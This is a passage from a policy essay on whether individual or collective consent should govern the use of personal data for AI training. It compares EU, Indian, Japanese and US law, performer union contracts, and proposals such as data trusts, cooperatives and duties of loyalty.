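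Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, is more worried about the definition of personal data. As summarised in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he welcomes the withdrawal of the Commission's new definition but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He thinks reviving it would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. He also argues that other changes under discussion would weaken people's rights to be informed, to object and to get a remedy.

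The Council's text gives him some reason for concern. It doesn't change the definition, but KIberblick points out that a new Article 25a would bring back part of the idea. Data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal when held by a company that can't identify the people behind it. This could be reasonable for a table of blood pressures, but for forum posts it depends on what "can't identify" means now that an AI agent can sometimes find a writer's name for a few dollars.

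Companies mostly want legal certainty. EAIF (2026), which speaks for European AI start-ups, says that doubt about the legal basis has led some European companies to train their models outside the EU, which doesn't benefit the people whose data is used. *Getting the Digital Omnibus right* (2026), a letter from 13 business and consumer groups sent while the clause was still in a recital, warned that national authorities would each interpret it differently. The complaint is fair, because small companies can least afford to settle the question in court. But it is an argument for a clear rule, which could also be strict.

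The letter also objects to the rule on sensitive data, which its signatories call "identify-to-avoid" because a company has to look for health data to delete it. Software that searches a crawl for people with epilepsy is processing their health data. The danger seems manageable if the software deletes each post immediately and keeps no list, but an error in either step would create the kind of record that Article 9 is meant to prevent.

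Some defenders also distrust the regulators who would interpret the rules. The letter says the EDPB has a mandate with a single objective and will tend to read the law as broadly as it can. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes member states for dropping a plan to give another body the power to interpret what counts as personal data. The draft on scraping is some evidence against this view, since the EDPB could have told developers they needed consent but did not.

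### India exempts what people publish themselves

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 looks stricter than the GDPR. To process personal data, a company needs either consent or one of a short list of "legitimate uses", such as responding to a medical emergency or certain employment purposes. The Act has no general ground of legitimate interest, so a developer can't justify processing by weighing its own interests against other people's.

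The Act doesn't apply, however, to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone had a legal duty to publish. The Act's example is a woman who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views. A developer can scrape her blog without her consent and has no duty under the Act to inform her, let her object or erase anything.

On the epilepsy forum, the Act doesn't cover the woman's own post if anyone can read it. It does cover her sister's account of the same seizures, because the woman didn't publish it, so a developer would need the woman's consent to use it. A crawler can't distinguish facts people posted about themselves from facts others posted about them, so a developer that took the rule seriously would have to leave out most forums. Other developers would probably treat everything public as exempt and wait for someone to complain.

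The exemption also applies regardless of whom she was writing for. European regulators at least consider whether a reader could expect the new use, while under the Indian Act it matters only who made the data public. The Act is also unclear about what happens to existing copies if she later deletes the post.

Indian courts have had little chance to resolve these questions. In November 2025, the government issued the rules that put the Act into effect, and gave companies 18 months to comply with most of them. The next month, a government committee proposed giving developers an automatic copyright licence to train on any work they can lawfully access, in return for royalties. Authors would be paid but could not refuse, and the people their works describe would get nothing.

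In January 2026, Japan's privacy regulator proposed a different approach, under which companies could collect sensitive data that is already public, and share personal data with one another, without consent if they used it only to produce statistics, including some kinds of AI development. This is close to Bun and colleagues' view that learning a general pattern doesn't invade anyone's privacy. It would suit a model that learned only general patterns, but language models can also memorize personal details such as someone's email address.

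### The United States mostly regulates around the edges

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a developer there usually doesn't need a legal ground for processing personal data. About 20 states have passed consumer privacy laws, but these generally leave out public information. California's exclusion is especially wide. It covers information a company reasonably believes a person has made public, as well as information revealed by someone the person told without limiting the audience.

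The three approaches treat the same two texts quite differently, assuming both are on the open web and someone could identify the woman.

| | Her own post about her seizures | Her sister's account of them |
|---|---|---|
| EU, on the EDPB's draft | Developers should avoid patient forums and delete health data they find | The same, and the exception for data she made public herself can't apply |
| India | Outside the Act | Needs her consent |
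| California | Probably excluded as public | Possibly excluded, depending on what she told her sister |

American lawmakers have focused on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. From July 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's privacy law must state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. The woman cannot learn anything about her own post from a summary that only confirms the data includes personal information, but it may help journalists and regulators decide where to look.

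The FTC also polices broken promises about data. In 2024 it warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms to train AI on data it already held. This protects users who were promised something, but not people whose pages a company scraped without ever having promised them anything.

Fair use has so far largely let AI companies train on copyrighted work without the owner's consent, much as legitimate interest can let them use personal data in Europe. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books by training on them, though one stressed that authors with better evidence of lost sales might win. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. How a company obtained the books therefore mattered a great deal, even though it needed no permission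 to train on them.

In a few areas, American law still requires consent. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue companies that don't. To settle one such lawsuit, Clearview AI agreed in 2022 to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. Under the FTC's revised rules on children's privacy, an online service for children needs separate consent from a parent before it gives a child's data to another company for AI training. Operators had until April 2026 to comply.

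## Where should individual or collective permission still decide?

American lawmakers still require consent for face scans and children's data, but not for most other training data. These requirements could be left over from older privacy law, or they could be the start of the right list of data that should need permission. Defenders of consent think the retreat from it has gone too far, and their arguments fit some kinds of data much better than others.

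### Someone always decides

If the person the data describes doesn't decide how it is used, a company or an official will. Under the EDPB's draft on scraping, the developer decides first. Even Solove, who thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, doesn't want officials to decide for people. He argues that they would have to micromanage countless uses of data and would overrule people who are happy to swap their data for a discount. The law leaves adults free to make many foolish choices, and he wants them to keep some of that freedom over their data.

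This is a good argument for letting people say yes, but it helps less if someone wants to refuse a scraper, because no scraper was going to ask her. A yes can also affect strangers, like the man with the matching tattoo in Viljoen's example. But a personal veto doesn't depend on who holds office. The EU's proposed clause on AI training moved out of the binding text and back in within a year, and a patient with a right to refuse would not have to follow those changes.

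### Bad forms or a bad idea?

Defenders also say that consent fails because companies designed it badly and regulators let them, and there is decent evidence for this. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notice on a German website in experiments with more than 80,000 visitors, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to third-party cookies if they had to switch them on themselves. Companies that call consent meaningless often wrote the notices that made it meaningless. In *Context, Consent, and Control*, Salvaggio (2024) points out that Meta has no reason to fix its confusing form for opting out of AI training, because it keeps the data of everyone who gives up on the form.

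Enforcement matters too. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under the Illinois law on face scans. In November 2021 it shut down its face recognition system and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. Facebook gave other reasons for the shutdown, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive, but few privacy rules have had results on that scale.

Better design has limits, though, and Solove warns that a clear opt-in can embolden a company to use data more aggressively because it has proof of permission. Asking less often doesn't help either. American law once required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed which video they had watched. Netflix lobbied Congress for a change, and since 2013 one agreement can cover everything a person watches for two years, so people who would have hesitated to share a particular film may never be asked about it.

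So the defence works where one company asks a fairly narrow question and people can refuse without serious consequences. No redesign would help a crawler find the woman on the epilepsy forum, or let her consent on her sister's behalf.

### Wrongs that leave no damage

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, but he has still wronged you, because it was up to you who slept there. On this view, a developer could wrong the woman on the forum even if its model never produces a word about her.

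This would explain a complaint that Salvaggio often heard from artists, archivists and others, who felt uneasy about AI training but struggled to say why. Many of them wanted to be asked. Salvaggio also objects to the idea that AI involves so much data that no one person's data matters. A developer could say that to each person in the training set and end up needing no one's permission.

The comparison with a bedroom is a bit loaded. The woman put her post where strangers could read it, and people use each other's words without asking all the time. If every such use were wrong, it would be wrong for a biographer to write about a politician who would rather not be written about, or for a doctor to treat the next patient better after reading the woman's post on the forum.

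On Healey's account, the patient needs a claim before anyone can violate it. She probably has one because the post is about her body, she wrote it for other patients, and the developer keeps a copy and sells what it makes. Her claim is weaker than the one against the napping stranger, and it might be outweighed when asking is impossible and the use does a lot of good. It counts for much more when a developer could easily have asked, the material is as personal as a voice or a medical file, and a refusal would make a real difference.

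### Voices and likenesses

Actors have gone furthest in working out the terms of such permission. Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, made agreements with two AI voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors choose whether to take part and gave them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is still unclear how well these agreements protect actors.

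The union's contract for advertisements is more specific. It covers "digital replicas", programs that can generate new performances from an actor's voice or image. According to SAG-AFTRA (2025), a producer must give the actor a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use and ask again before going beyond it. Permission for future advertisements covers only the same advertiser and product line. The actor usually earns at least 1.5 session fees for each advertisement that uses the replica. When the right to keep the replica expires, the producer has 90 days to delete every copy and certify the deletion in writing.

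These terms work fairly well for Pistilli and Trevelin's voice actor, who agreed to audiobooks but whose replicated voice might end up being used for hate speech. The contract names the permitted uses, and a company can delete the replica because it is a separate program, whereas nobody can delete a single post from a language model that way.

Whether actors agree freely is less certain. Under the 2023 film and television contract, a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not accept a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*. The union answered that producers had always been able to do this, and that actors would now at least know in advance.

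British actors have pressed for similar terms. In an indicative ballot reported by Screen Daily, 99% of those voting were ready to refuse digital scans. The resulting offer from producers limits permission to a specific project and rules out "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). Creamer (2026) reports in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* that almost 8,000 members of the union Equity had until 30 November to vote on the offer.

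An actor's permission covers her replica but not a "synthetic", a generated character that resembles no specific person. In *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, tells TheWrap that the main difference is that a replica has a performer behind it, with rights to payment and consent. Under the union's 2026 film and television contract, studios say they won't use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". An actor who refuses every scan could still lose a part to a character generated by a model trained on thousands of her colleagues.

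Most people have no union to negotiate for them. In June 2026, a Senate committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). The worry is reasonable because a platform that could be liable for an unauthorised replica may remove a lawful parody to be safe.

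### Intimate images, medical records, children and chats

With intimate images, each use needs its own permission. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Agreeing to the making of a picture doesn't count as agreeing to its publication, and it would be odd if either counted as agreeing to training. But a model trained only on pictures of consenting adults can still produce a fake nude of a woman who never posed for one. Making that image should require her permission, whatever the people in the training data agreed to.

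Hospitals know who their patients are and can ask their permission for a specific purpose. A patient might agree to epilepsy research but refuse to help train a commercial chatbot. Health services don't always ask. In 2025 NHS England paused work on Foresight, a model trained on the de-identified records of 57 million people, after doctors' organisations complained that nobody had consulted them about using GP records this way. But a patient can't give permission on her relatives' behalf for what her records reveal about them, and a model trained only on volunteers may serve other patients worse.

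A parent has to decide for a young child. Parental permission can work for a limited use, such as a reading tutor that adapts to one pupil's mistakes. It works badly for a general-purpose model, because the child may disagree at 18 and nobody can reliably remove the data by then. That is a good reason to keep children's data out of such models even when a parent agrees. Parents often don't get the choice. As Salvaggio notes, the LAION-5B image collection included pictures of children and details that could identify them.

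Chatbot companies could easily ask users for permission to train on their conversations, but a user who agrees in January doesn't know what she will type in June, when her marriage may be ending. A company could ask again after a conversation about health or family, when she knows what she would be giving away. She still couldn't agree on behalf of the people she mentions. If she asks what to do when her sister has a seizure, her sister has had no chance to refuse.

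### Weaker permissions and stronger duties

Several proposals try to keep some of the value of consent without asking everyone about everything.

| Proposal | Who decides | What happens to people who disagree | Helps most with | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murky consent | The user, then a regulator or court | They can refuse, but silence may count as weak permission | Misleading requests, and perhaps memorization | Scraped data |
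| Dynamic or tiered consent | Each person | Their own answer stands | Vague permissions | Scale, aggregation, inference, finished models |
| Duty of loyalty | The company, then a court | The duty applies whatever they clicked | Inferences used against a company's own users | People with no link to the company |
| Data trust | Trustees | They can leave, but finished models stay as they are | Scale | Inference from non-members' data |
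| Data cooperative | Members, by vote or project by project | It depends on the rules | Scale and bargaining power | Inference, unless nearly everyone joins |
| Collective bargaining | A union and employers | The contract covers them too | Scale and bargaining power | Scraping by outsiders |

Solove proposes treating a click as "murky consent", somewhere between yes and no. It would give a company only a weak, limited licence, which a regulator or court could declare invalid. The company would also owe people duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting their reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risk. It could probably use people's chats to fix errors in its chatbot, but not to train a model that scores them for insurers. The last duty might also require it to test a model for memorization before releasing it.

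This is still a proposal, and the duties seem to provide most of the protection. If they already ensure that a use is acceptable, it isn't obvious what clicking to consent adds beyond letting people refuse. Solove would probably reply that he wants to protect that choice. His preference for keeping consent murky is harder to accept for voices, because actors want clear permission that also makes its limits clear.

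Tiered consent lets people choose from a menu of uses, such as medical research but not commercial products. Dynamic consent lets them change their answers and respond to new projects, usually through a website. The CHRIS health study in northern Italy has used dynamic consent with more than 13,000 participants. The closest equivalent in AI may be FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people that Sony released in 2025. Sony paid the people pictured and lets them withdraw, but the collection is for testing models for bias, not training them. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which was scraped from the web, had about a thousand times as many photographs.

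Both methods give people more questions to answer. Software could answer for them, but an earlier attempt at this, the "Do Not Track" setting in browsers, could be ignored by websites and became irrelevant. Solove also doubts that software can weigh the risks and rewards of each use as the person would.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a duty of loyalty in American privacy law, which would forbid a company to use people's data against their interests, whatever they had agreed to. This duty suits the case of the cancer survivor whose chatbot hinted at the illness on an insurance form, since the same company had the survivor's disclosure and drafted the answers. A duty of loyalty would have required the company to leave the hints out.

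Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from the uses that the new duty would forbid. A legislature could say which duty comes first, but putting the new duty first would require some companies to give up much of their business. India's privacy Act calls companies "data fiduciaries" without imposing a general duty of loyalty, and nobody seems to have tested such a duty against AI training. Loyalty can also be bad for outsiders. A doorbell company could serve Alice perfectly by sharing her alerts with the police without making Cara next door any safer.

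### Trusts and cooperatives

In a data trust, members transfer their data rights to trustees, who must act in the members' interests. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence (2019) proposed having many trusts with different policies, so that people who disliked one trust could move to another. Experiments with data trusts for AI have been small. In 2024 the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British choirs to train AI models that sing, and the Serpentine gallery in London set up an experimental trust to give the singers a collective say over the recordings.

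Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has gone further with an approach close to the Indigenous data principles. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for their language and has kept control of them. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model on 680,000 hours, more than 2,000 times as much. Asking a community can therefore provide enough data for a good narrow tool, but it is not clear that it can for a general one.

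Members of the Swiss health cooperative MIDATA own it and vote on how to run it, but each member decides individually which research projects may use their data.

If members agree to sell only as a group, they can also stop platforms from buying their data so cheaply. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform got two people's data for almost nothing, although one of them might value her privacy at 10. If they could sell only together, they would want at least 10.5 and the platform would offer at most 2, so there would be no sale. The other person, who would happily have sold for 0.5, would lose her chance to sell.

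Withholding data as a group does much less to prevent inference, because the first few people who share reveal most of what the group has in common. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.3, a cooperative that persuaded 990 of 1,000 patients to withhold their data would raise the remaining uncertainty about a patient who refused only from 70% to 76%.

### Bargaining over training

Unions have won the clearest collective control over AI training, though only in some cases. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements, producers need the union's consent to train generative AI on actors' work or to let anyone else do so. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025) calls these restrictions the first of their kind. Members approved the contract by 96.90% to 3.10% (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

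In film and television, the union could not get such a clause in 2023 even after striking for more than four months, Crabtree-Ireland says in No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*. The 2026 contract doesn't include one either. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio that licenses performances for AI training must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence and any payment. This applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and is training a commercial system for the public, so a studio training its own private model would not have to notify the union under this rule. The writers' 2026 agreement has a similar rule for scripts, and the directors' agreement requires some openness about licensing, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays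 at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026).

A union contract also binds people who didn't vote for it. Of the ballots returned on SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film and television contract, 91.42% were in favour (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, 2026), so roughly 17% of eligible members voted for it. Low turnout may mean that members trusted their negotiators, but it is weak evidence of individual consent.

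Collective permission also takes some freedom from members who want to say yes. SAG-AFTRA's rules forbid them to license their replicas for work outside a union contract, which stops producers from playing one actor off against another. The training clause for advertisements requires the union's consent but doesn't mention the individual actor's. For something as personal as a voice, a better rule would probably require both.

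Patients on a forum can't strike or bargain with an employer, but the forum's operator could let them vote on a proposed training licence. If 60% of members were in favour, a majority vote would release every thread, whereas requiring agreement from everyone who posted in a thread would release almost none of the long ones. The operator could let the outvoted 40% withdraw their own posts. However, a scraper with no contract could ignore the vote.
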